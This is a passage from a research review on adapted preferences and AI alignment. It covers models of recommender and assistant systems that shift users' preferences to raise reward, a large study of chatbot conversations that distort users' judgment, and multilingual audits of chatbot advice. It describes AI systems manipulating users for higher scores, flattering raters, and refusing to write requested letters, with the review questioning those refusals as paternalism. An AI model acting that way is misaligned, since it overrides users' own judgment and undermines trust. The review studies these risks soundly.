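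Two works from 2024 moved further from preferences. A report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants, by Gabriel and many co-authors, treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, so an assistant can fail by serving any one of them at the others' expense. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. We judge doctors similarly, by whether they practise good medicine as well as whether their patients are pleased. A standard for assistants that give wage advice might require them to mention unequal pay, even if most users picked the reply that left it out.

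Under this approach, the women's picks would no longer decide the outcome, but adapted preferences could still influence how people negotiate the standard, as they could influence the public reasoning that Sen proposes. Including people who have lived under other arrangements helps in both cases.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI should not be aligned with aggregated human preferences, because evolution shaped them for short-term survival in small groups. That objection applies equally to rich and poor, so it gives no special reason to distrust the preferences of people who have lived under constraint. It also leaves open who would decide which of our preferences to set aside.

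### When the system changes the person

Carroll and colleagues focus more on preferences that change while a system is serving them. They imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

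Elster would call this manipulation, since Alice lost no options. His doubt that contentment can be explained by its benefit to rulers applies much less here, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has raised the score. If soothing Alice raised the score, the benefit of her contentment explains why the assistant soothes her, even if no developer intended it.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step a system acts, the world changes, and a reward function scores what happened. The reward function is normally fixed, but in their version it depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which the system's actions can change. A designer who wants the highest total score must therefore decide which θ to use for scoring.

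In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally scores a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original state. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, and the table applies six of them to Bob over three days.

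| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Conspiracy theories every day | None | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's, as he is on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Shows them |
| Final reward | Bob's, as he is at the end | 300 | 30 | Shows them |
| Initial reward | Bob's, as he is at the start | −300 | 30 | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's, as he is today, ignoring later days | −100 on the first day | 10 on the first day | Does nothing |
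| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's on each day, but the system may not alter how he changes | Not allowed | 30 | Does nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, and none may do worse than if the system did nothing | Not allowed, because the original Bob loses | Allowed | Does nothing |

Under real-time reward, changing Bob lowers the reward by 100 on the first day but yields a net gain from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases where a change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores in the long run. Planning less far ahead does not always prevent influence. Clickbait raises a user's score today but makes him trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that plans only for today will keep serving it.

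Final reward is worse because it favours changing Bob, by 100 to 10, even if there is only one day. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots resembles final reward. People judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The other four notions give the right result for Bob partly because his preferences are good to begin with. If the designers first measured them after he had become a conspiracy theorist, initial reward would score three more days of conspiracy theories at 300 and three days without them at −300, so the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist. Myopic reward would have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and it is the danger closest to preference adaptation. If a woman first uses a system at 40, after she has given up wanting an education, it would take that as the starting point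 and might never mention a class.

Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from their original wants. In another example, adapted by Carroll and colleagues from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to take up poetry and keep him at it while he was miserable.

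A seventh notion, natural shifts reward, scores each day by the preferences the person would probably have had without the system. This allows people to change, but they would still be influenced by others without the system, as the brick carrier's employer and neighbours would still shape what she expects. The eighth, privileged reward, treats one state of mind as correct, such as Bob's original state. To choose that state, the designers must claim, as outsiders, to know the person's interests.

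The cautious notions also rule out help that people may be glad of. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired and welcomes once she is energised, and her scores are the same as Bob's. Under initial reward, myopic reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the trainer would not nudge her.

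Someone might want the trainer to nudge Diana but want the other system to leave Bob alone, and no rule that looks only at their scores can support both judgments. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right answer. Elster's condition on rankings had the same limit. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

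### Setting limits on influence

Later researchers accept that AI systems will influence preferences and ask what limits to set on that influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways current methods treat preferences as fixed: developers choose a static set of values for everyone, or an assistant personalises its behaviour to what a user seems to want now. Personalisation could be riskier for someone with adapted preferences, because the assistant would learn her low expectations in detail and keep meeting them.

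Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want researchers to treat alignment as a problem of governing how preferences develop. They describe preferences as having layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) that change over time, partly through people's use of technology. They also cite evidence that recommender systems narrow what users see and choose without making them more satisfied overall. Such narrowing could cause adaptation in the strict sense, since a person may stop wanting things she never sees.

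Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, which would help with the fox. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers present the options. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over time, within constraints on how it may change her. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, so in practice it would often recommend doing nothing.

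One of their constraints, inner coherence, limits the total conflict over time between a person's layers of preference. Suppose, with invented figures, that conflict scores between 0 and 1 each month and the limit is a total of 2. A wife who is content to defer to her husband scores 0 every month. If an assistant tells her about women who run their own businesses, she might spend three months torn between ambition and duty, scoring 1 each month, before deciding to start one. Her total would be 3, so the constraint would forbid the conversation. A thoroughly adapted person can be perfectly coherent, as Bovens's critics pointed out, and learning about alternatives is likely to disturb her.

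Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person approve of what happened when she looks back at the end. It would protect Alice if she came to regret the fast food, but not if the assistant had soothed her successfully, because she would then approve. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and false belief, and Alice's protection would have to come mostly from these.

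They are more willing than Khader to think that some preferences need correction. They cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. They describe preferences for smoking and drug use as legitimate targets of intervention, and conclude that institutions treat shaping preferences as a necessary response to "distorted preferences". Strong medical evidence shows that smoking is harmful. But to call a woman's preference to look after her parents "distorted" because unequal power shaped it is to assert premise 2 of the outsider's argument. An AI system would need the same support for that premise as anyone else.

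### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a chatbot was distorting its users' judgment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. By values they mean guiding principles that last across situations. In one of their examples, a person believes that a forest matters, but a conversation with an AI system pressures her, without her being aware of it, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

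A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for harm. For value judgments, they measured how far users handed moral decisions to the chatbot. In mild cases, a user occasionally asks its opinion. In moderate cases, she regularly uses it to decide what is right. In severe cases, she systematically hands over her moral judgment, for instance by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

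| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
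| Signs that actions had actually gone against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgments had actually become distorted | None found |

When users did hand over moral judgments, they most often asked about people in their own lives. The chatbot called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users seldom disagreed. Some of these verdicts may have been right. If Vasanti had asked whether her husband's beatings were abuse, the chatbot would have been right to say yes, yet the study could have counted a series of such answers as potential distortion.

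The lack of confirmed cases for value judgments is weak reassurance, because Sharma and colleagues could detect a case only if the user said in the same conversation that she regretted the judgment. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret, just as the deferential wife sees nothing wrong with deferring. Sharma and colleagues compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

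Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models rated the conversations. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study examined each conversation separately and covered only one company's users, so it cannot show how anyone's preferences changed over months, or how often this happens with other chatbots.

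Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations overall. The share was much lower where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. Approval therefore depends partly on when the user gives it, and a system trained only on immediate ratings would miss much of the regret. It would also miss people who never feel regret because their expectations have changed.

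Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would favour such replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and had a preference model choose among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the preference model also did little to steer the chatbot away from such replies.

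Under the test, a reply counted as respecting the user if it declined to judge, asked for her consent, or referred her back to her own values. That is a reasonable safeguard against a chatbot that imposes its own opinions, but it does less for a woman who asks whether she is wrong to want a job when her family needs her at home. If the chatbot only asks her what she values, she may answer with what her family taught her. Telling her what work is available and what other women in her position have done would give her something to compare those values with and still leave the decision to her.

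## Cultural bias when an AI judges that a preference reflects oppression

A chatbot has to work out a woman's position before it can tell her what others in that position have done. Suppose a woman writes, "My husband would rather I stayed at home, and I'm happy to. Can you help me resign politely?" To treat her contentment as a product of oppression, the chatbot would have to understand her situation correctly from two sentences, guess what else she could do, apply some standard of a good life, and infer her culture from her name, language or writing style.

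If an AI got each of the four parts of this judgment right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time. In practice, the errors would probably occur together. An AI that wrongly took a woman for a member of a strict religious community could then misjudge her alternatives and values as well.

A search found no audits that check when models treat a contented person's preference as a result of oppression. Researchers have tested parts of this judgment, usually by sending a model the same request several times, changing one detail each time, such as the language or the user's nationality, and comparing the replies.

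### One letter in nine languages

Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, come closest to a direct test. They wrote a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her phone's location. She refused at first because she wanted some space, and he told her that refusing meant she didn't care about him. Now she blames herself, has decided to share her location, and asks for help with a letter of apology. In June 2026 the researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. They recorded whether each reply included the letter, described the tracking as control, disputed her self-blame, and affirmed her right to decide.

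In every language, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to write the letter. The other five models varied a great deal, and the table shows their results in six of the languages. The last three columns show the share of replies that described the tracking as control, broken down by the reason the woman reported for it.

| Language | Refused to write the letter | Control named: he loves her | Control named: he wants to keep her safe | Control named: his ex cheated on him |
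|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| English | 70% | 64% | 61% | 54% |
| Russian | 55% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Arabic | 50% | 60% | 73% | 50% |
| Hindi | 36% | 53% | 83% | 40% |
| Chinese | 20% | 60% | 70% | 63% |

The Hindi row shows that a single clause can change how a model reads a situation. The boyfriend does the same thing in every version, but the models called it control twice as often when he said he wanted to keep her safe as when he had a painful past. In Russian, his reason made no difference.

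In 49% of their Hindi and Chinese replies, the five models also endorsed the woman's self-blame or described the surveillance as devotion, compared with 10% of their English replies. Chang and colleagues did not validate this measure separately against human coders, so it is less certain than the others.

Chang and colleagues conjecture that the models guessed a culture from the language of the request, which never mentioned a country, and deferred to that culture. Some of their results count against this. They chose Hebrew and Arabic as related languages from one region, yet Hebrew speakers would have got much more protection than Arabic speakers. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese developers, refused in 2% and 25% of Chinese cases but in 84% and 96% of English ones, which could mean that their developers did less safety training in Chinese. Under either explanation, a woman writing in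 Chinese from Toronto would get less protection than if she wrote in English.

Their scoring also raises a question about paternalism. A model that explained the problem and then wrote the letter counted as having complied. The preferred reply was an outright refusal, which is the fifth of the six responses on the aid worker's scale. Chang and colleagues answer that affirming a woman's agency gives her more room to decide. That is a good reason to affirm her agency, but it does not justify refusing her request. One could defend the refusal by saying that the boyfriend might use a written confession against her, and that she can still write one herself.

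Her message also makes the case easier than most, because in it she says what she wanted before he objected and that she is giving way so that he won't be angry or sad. The woman who is happy to resign hasn't told the model whether she ever wanted something else or whether she is giving way to anyone.

### Whose idea of a good life

Models also bring their own values to a conversation. One earlier audit listed in *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models' default answers reflected Western European values. The research that Chang and colleagues review found that models' answers most closely matched those of people in the United States and a few European and South American countries.

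Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how far a country cue changes this. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people across the world about religion, family, work and politics, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured how far each answer was from the answers of people in the matching country, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). When the question was in English and the prompt gave no country, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer the answers came to those of local people when the prompt changed. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

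| Change to the prompt | How far the answers moved | How much closer they came to local answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in the local language | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Also say "I am from" the country | 0.15 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Tell the model to answer as if it were from there | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Ask how someone from there would answer | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

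A user who says where she is from therefore gets different answers, but they are hardly closer to what people there believe. Models did better when asked to predict other people's answers, particularly about religion and gender roles. So they seem to contain some rough information about how countries differ on the topics that matter most here, but mostly don't use it when a user only mentions her country.

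Wedgwood and colleagues warn that even an accurate prediction would describe a country, not the woman who is asking. Their measure also favours majority views, because each model gave a single answer to each question. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, the best possible score is 0.4 (lower is better), and only the majority's answer achieves it.

### The same dilemma with a different nationality

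Agreeing with a survey statement differs from telling a person what to do. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas. In one, a family is arranging a marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, an eldest child with ageing parents gets an offer abroad, and a religious festival clashes with a professional opportunity. None of the dilemmas is about veiling. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

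Nigeria is the cleanest comparison, because the dilemmas stayed in English and the scoring models were always given the country. Replies averaged 4.17 when the prompt named no country and about 3.8 when it included "I am from Nigeria". The average fell much further, to 3.05, when the English dilemmas included "I am from India", but the word "India" may also have affected the scoring. Although each average covers only 30 replies, they are good evidence that one sentence about nationality can push advice towards family and community.

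Jeripity Venkata's main finding is that all three models are much more individualist than people in most of the countries studied. This finding is unreliable because the comparison uses the wrong survey questions. It treats question 75 as a measure of attitudes to women's roles and question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, question 75 is about confidence in universities and question 45 is about greater respect for authority.

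The audit would have a deeper problem even if its questions were correct. The wife in the dilemma says she does not want to give up her career, so a reply that helps her keep it takes her side. Counting that reply as biased because her compatriots think wives should stay at home would judge the model by whether it agrees with them. None of the ten users says they want to comply, so the audit also cannot show how models respond to people who are content to defer.

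Advice also depends on what a model assumes a person can safely do. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language forum about interpersonal problems and had them choose between confronting the other person, disengaging and finding a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English, 28.8% when they worked in one of 12 other languages, and 32.3% when they answered in English in the role of a native speaker of one of those languages. Won and Hu stress that these results describe the models, not speakers of the languages. Nobody knows which advice would suit a real Korean user better, but her power to stand up to her brother does not change with the language she types in.

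The way a person writes can have similar effects. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of race, gender and age in users' writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. A non-White woman choosing between a job and staying at home might therefore be told to expect less pay than she could get, and turn the job down for that reason. If she then said she was happy at home, the model's response to signs of her race would have helped to shape that preference.

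### When "her culture" is only the majority

Khader warns that outsiders who are too quick to see oppression can confuse difference with deprivation. An AI could avoid that mistake by deferring to what most people around a woman believe, but it would then side against women who disagree with them. The Pirzada women Narayan discusses belonged to one community but held many different views about the burqa.

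Suppose 70 of every 100 women in a district approve of arranged marriage and 30 do not (the figures are invented). A system that assumed approval would be wrong about 30% of the women. But women who approve of the custom have less reason to ask for advice about it. If the dissenters were three times as likely to ask, they would make up 90 of every 160 users, or 56%, and the system would be wrong about most of the women it advised.

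*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared 10 models with people from 10 countries in 12 areas of life, and found that the models tended to exaggerate how much people within a culture agree, even when they identified the common view correctly. Models can also repeat stereotypes. In an example from *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), researchers asked a model to answer in Bengali what a married Hindu woman with many children probably does every day, and it replied that the most important thing for Hindu women was to keep the house successful, clean and tidy. The question invited a generalisation, and one example cannot show how common such replies are. But if a model gave the same answer to a Hindu woman asking whether to look for work, it would be presenting one view of her duties as a fact about her religion.

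Developers may even reward deference. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tests whether models respond appropriately to Arabic culture, on topics including modesty and family honour. Its instructions require that the questions not mention Arabs or Islam, and that a model answer "very differently" depending on whether an "Eastern" or "Western" person seems to be asking. Varying the answer makes some sense for etiquette, since a visitor to a conservative household would want to know what might offend. It is a poor rule for a daughter asking whether she may disagree with her father, because a model would lose marks for giving her the answer it would give a Western user.

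### Two women who turn down a job

Imagine two women send a chatbot the same message: "My parents want me to turn down a job in another city and look after my grandmother. I've decided to do as they ask. Can you help me write to the employer?" Ngozi adds that she is from Nigeria, and Ingrid adds that she is from Norway.

The chatbot could ask Ngozi whether her family is forcing her and praise Ingrid for her kindness. Or it could write Ngozi's letter at once, with a remark about the importance of family in her culture, and ask Ingrid whether she has thought about her own future. Jeripity Venkata's Nigerian results give a weak reason to expect the second pattern. In both cases, the chatbot would be using nationality in place of evidence, because the messages are otherwise identical.

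A chatbot could treat Ingrid and Ngozi consistently and still suggest different ways of getting help with the grandmother, because Norway and Nigeria have different employment laws and different services for old people. But it should be equally likely to write the letter for either woman, to mention that the employer might agree to a later starting date, and to ask what would happen if she said no. It should also need the same evidence before suggesting that someone is pressuring her. If Ingrid mentions that her father has taken her passport, the chatbot should treat this as seriously as it would if Ngozi had said it.

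Suppose it would be dangerous to refuse for 30% of Nigerian women who send this message and 5% of Norwegian women (again, invented figures). The chatbot should perhaps worry a little more about Ngozi, but it can ask both women what their parents would do if they took the job. Say that 90% of those who could safely refuse would answer that their parents would be disappointed but accept it, and that 20% of those in danger would say the same. If both women give this answer, the chance of danger falls to about 9% for Ngozi and 1% for Ingrid. One question has cut the difference between them from 25 percentage points to under 8, and it is so easy to ask that there is no reason to put it to only one of them.

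A developer can test for consistency by swapping the countries and comparing many replies. If the chatbot wrote the letter in 190 of 200 cases for each woman, but asked about pressure in 120 of Ngozi's cases and 30 of Ingrid's, it would be helping them equally but treating Ngozi's choice with more suspicion. The developer should also try the message as if from a son, to check for a different bias in which the model questions daughters who care for a grandmother but congratulates sons. In languages such as Hindi and Russian, verb endings often reveal the writer's sex, so the model may be able to guess it even when the user hasn't mentioned it.

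Equal rates would not be enough, because a chatbot that never asked anyone about pressure would be consistent and would miss every woman in danger. A chatbot also has to respond to the facts, and Chang and colleagues found a hopeful sign of this. When the boyfriend became more distressed and the woman said this scared her, the five less reliable models named the control more often, in 73% of replies instead of 65%. The effect did not differ reliably between languages.

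### What the remedies achieve

Telling a model about the user's culture is the easiest remedy. *Measuring the Machine* summarises an audit in which cultural prompts brought models closer to local survey answers in over 70% of countries but did not remove the bias. Wedgwood and colleagues found very small gains from stating a user's country. Both results concern how well models match a population, so someone who disagrees with its prevailing views could be worse off after the improvement.

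Details about the particular case are probably more useful to a model than a person's nationality. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) tested models on Indian customs, including Toloni Biyah, the first of two marriage ceremonies for girls in some Assamese communities. It takes place in a room that no man may enter, so a model that took "first marriage" literally could mistake the rite for a child marriage. Models given bare descriptions made errors about kinship, marriage and religion, and clearer descriptions may have helped them. Users may not know which details a model needs, so the model should ask.

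A more expensive remedy is to collect judgments from a wider range of people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that the people whose preferences train models are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. Recruiting different raters would bring in other views, but those views could be lost if developers combined everyone's choices into a single score, as happened with the brick carriers who wanted to hear about equal pay.

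An experiment with survey answers suggests that this danger is real. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on the answers of people from 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as particular people from those countries. Training improved the models' match with the real people by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made their answers much more uniform. Real people chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models chose between 1.06 and 1.71. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real people scored 37.9, while the models scored at least 17.5 before training and at most 10.6 after. When asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time, although most of the real people had answered that they trusted them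 somewhat.

Zhang and colleagues trained on only 20 people per country and did not test the methods that learn from raters' comparisons, which may behave differently. Their result still shows that the average match can improve while nearly all the disagreement disappears, so developers who hire more varied raters should measure both.

Gârbacea would rather have each model learn the preferences of its user. This would help the dissenter, since the system would learn that she disagrees with her neighbours. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalization, but these were measured on a general benchmark, not on personal advice. Personalization does little for a woman whose preferences are themselves in doubt, and Gârbacea accepts that it could lock in a person's present values.

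*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method removes details about the user that are irrelevant to the question, generates the content of the answer, and then adapts only the style to the user. The researchers designed it for cases where a model's accuracy on the same question varied with the user's stated identity. It would suit the letter to the employer, since Ngozi and Ingrid would get the same draft. But it is hard to decide which details are irrelevant. If the system deleted "I am from Nigeria", it could not tell Ngozi which home-care services were available to her, but keeping the sentence could also affect whether it asked her about pressure. A developer could have the model decide what to ask before it receives the user's country, and look up the services afterwards.

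## When an AI could legitimately discount what a person says she wants

A chatbot that treated Ngozi and Ingrid alike would still need a rule for when to doubt what either of them says she wants. The outsider's argument has the same four premises when an AI adviser makes it, but the adviser is in a different position from an aid worker or a doctor when it tries to support those premises.

### What an AI adviser has to go on

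| | Aid worker | Doctor | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Her home, family and neighbours, perhaps over months | Her body, test results and medical records | Mostly what she types |
| Options the adviser can add | Lessons, childcare, a loan | Treatment | Information, draft letters, some online tasks |
| People whom one habit of judgment affects | Perhaps hundreds | Perhaps thousands | Possibly millions |
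| Accountability | To an agency and its donors | To a professional body and the courts | To a company that gains when she comes back |
| Knowledge of alternatives | Good on local ones | Good on medical ones | Wide, but unreliable on local details |

When the woman who ate last said that she got enough food, a blood test gave the aid worker a reason to doubt her. A chatbot has no such test, and almost all its evidence comes from the person whose words are in doubt. If she doesn't mention that her husband keeps her wages, perhaps because he is watching her type, the chatbot will not learn it from the conversation.

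An AI's advantage is knowing what else she could do. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, says that a rational choice requires beliefs about the options, their possible outcomes, and the likelihood and value of each outcome. An AI system can help with each, for instance by suggesting options the person had missed. Villiger adds that a suggested option may not exist, which is why chemists still have to test the drugs that AI systems design. A chatbot that told a woman about an imaginary childcare grant would weaken her position in an argument with her husband.

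Villiger also holds that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational. In such a choice, the person cannot know beforehand how much she will value the outcome, and there are no data from which she could find out. This limit would apply even to an unbiased system that drew the right conclusions from all the available data. Going out to work after 15 years at home may be such a choice. A chatbot can report how other women felt afterwards, but not whether this woman would come to agree with them. It can therefore know far more than she does about the alternatives without knowing what is good for her, which premise 3 requires it to know.

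Scale makes an AI's mistakes worse. If one aid worker wrongly doubts 5 women in every 100, her colleagues may judge the same women differently. A model that wrongly doubts 5% of 2 million women misjudges 100,000 of them, probably in similar ways, and a woman who asks again will often get much the same answer. But a developer can run thousands of test messages and correct the pattern, which nobody can do with an aid worker's hunches.

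An adviser on this scale can also steer people without refusing them anything. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears that AI-driven "nudges", which change what people do without changing their options, could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out is an example of a nudge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that many equivalent frames produce roughly the same choices, and that a frame nobody designed is not a policy. He would rather build AI systems that ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the judgment to the user.

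He cites an analysis that, after correcting for unpublished failures, found no remaining evidence that nudges work. This counts against the claim that nudges are inevitable, but also against the fear that they will take over. A conversation can influence someone more than a pension form can, though. If a chatbot mentions the women who liked working and leaves out those whose marriages suffered, it has influenced its user, whatever order it lists the options in.

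### Where a chatbot's discounting takes effect

An official who discounts a woman's lack of interest in reading can fund a class anyway. A chatbot has no budget, so it can give her preference less weight in only a few ways. It can mention an alternative she has not asked about. It can record in its memory that she turned down one job in March because her husband objected, instead of storing "does not want paid work" as a permanent fact. Its developer can also give her choices less influence over the replies other people receive.

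The case for discounting is strongest in training, where one person's adapted preference can limit what other people are offered, as Breakey warned. A developer who stopped the brick carriers' choices from removing the note about equal pay would not interfere with any of the women. She would not have to decide which of them had adapted, because the note would also be worth including for those who were frightened or badly informed.

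### Conditions for going further

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capabilities approach to work out when an AI system benefits someone and when it wrongs her. They distinguish a person's considered values from passing preferences that may conflict with them. They also allow that her values may have several dimensions that can't be added together. The ratings here are invented and describe a woman who cares about her work and her family.

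| Option | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 9 | 4 |
| Part-time job | 6 | 8 |
| Staying at home | 3 | 9 |
| Unpaid work in her husband's shop | 3 | 6 |

The shop is worse than the part-time job on both counts, so she has no reason to choose it. Each of the other three options is unbeaten, because any option that is better on one count is worse on the other. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if, for each unbeaten option, it leaves her something at least as good on every count. An adviser who closed off staying at home would fail this test. The part-time job's higher total, 14 against 12 for home, would not change this, because adding the scores is not the woman's own way of comparing the options.

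London and Heidari accept that paternalism is occasionally justified. A man who wants an uptown train says goodbye and steps, distracted, onto a downtown one, and his friend pulls him off. They give four conditions, three of which they take from the philosopher Alan Goldman:

- The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed and thinking carefully.
- The man does not know some fact that would change his choice.
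- The friend has no chance to tell him in time.
- The burden on the man does not outweigh the risk of his missing what he wants.

A chatbot almost never meets the third condition, because it is already talking to the person and can tell her any fact she lacks. The second condition does not cover adapted values either. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work, so on their account a wife whose considered values include deference would defer even if she knew everything. They also warn that an adviser's certainty about another person's values is likely to be badly calibrated, so mistakes will be common. Their conditions do not permit an AI to act against what the wife says she wants, but they leave open whether it may doubt her.

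The arguments in earlier sections suggest that a chatbot needs evidence of constraint, besides the preference itself, before it doubts what a woman says she wants. If her partner keeps her bank card, that is evidence. Her wish to give up work is not. A chatbot that treated it as evidence would doubt her simply because it had learned to favour careers, much as Barnes's critics doubted a blind woman's contentment because they assumed that blindness was bad.

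The AI also needs to find out whether she is turning the job down to accommodate her husband or because she herself doesn't want it. It can start by asking whether she would still turn it down if her husband were happy either way. If she would take it, she may need help with her husband or the working hours. If she would still turn it down, the AI would need other evidence to conclude that adaptation is a likelier explanation than an ordinary dislike of the job.

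Openness matters because a chatbot can raise a doubt with the person directly. Colburn asked whether a preference would survive if the person who holds it learned what caused it, and one can ask the same about an adviser's influence. If a chatbot would lose its influence on a woman by telling her "I mentioned part-time work because you said your husband objected", it should not influence her that way. London and Heidari count it as deception to filter what a person learns to get her to choose as one would like. She must also be able to reject the doubt and get the letter she asked for without more questions.

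The evidence an AI needs before discounting what a person says she wants depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that her decision is bad for her, *b* the good a response does if the decision is bad, and *c* the harm it does if the decision isn't. The response is worth making when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). A polite question might do 19 units of good or 1 of harm, so it is worth asking if the chance is above 5%. Refusing to write a letter might do only 2 units of good, since she can write it herself, and 8 of harm if it insults her and ends the conversation, so the chance would have to be above 80%. These figures are invented, and the calculation covers only consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to treat a competent adult as incompetent would object to the refusal even if the chance were 95%.

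| Response | What would justify it | Agreed or contested |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A reason that would apply to anyone who wrote the same message, and her freedom not to answer | Largely agreed, though the question itself can insult |
| Informing | True facts that bear on her reasons, including the drawbacks | Agreed when she asks; contested when she doesn't |
| Adding options | Options that exist and that she can refuse | Largely agreed |
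| Giving less weight | Evidence of constraint besides the preference, signs that it is not a bargain, and openness about the doubt | Contested: Dorsey would look for some defect other than adaptation, Enoch for an injustice, and Khader for harm that the woman would come to recognise |
| Refusing to help | Serious harm from the help itself, and somewhere else for her to get it | Contested, even when the user seems to be under pressure |
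| Overriding | Her own earlier request, or an emergency in which nobody can ask her | Contested even then; most of the writers reject it as a remedy for adaptation |

As an example of an earlier request, London and Heidari describe a person who installs software to stop himself from sending messages when drunk. Because he sets the limit himself, nobody else has to guess what he values. The limit is brief and narrow, and it is meant to prevent something he can foresee.

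### Advisers designed to disagree

Some proposals would have users ask for disagreement in advance. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want every provider to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing rather than immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly justify any challenge by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. With her consent, developers would follow up days or weeks later to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards her goals.

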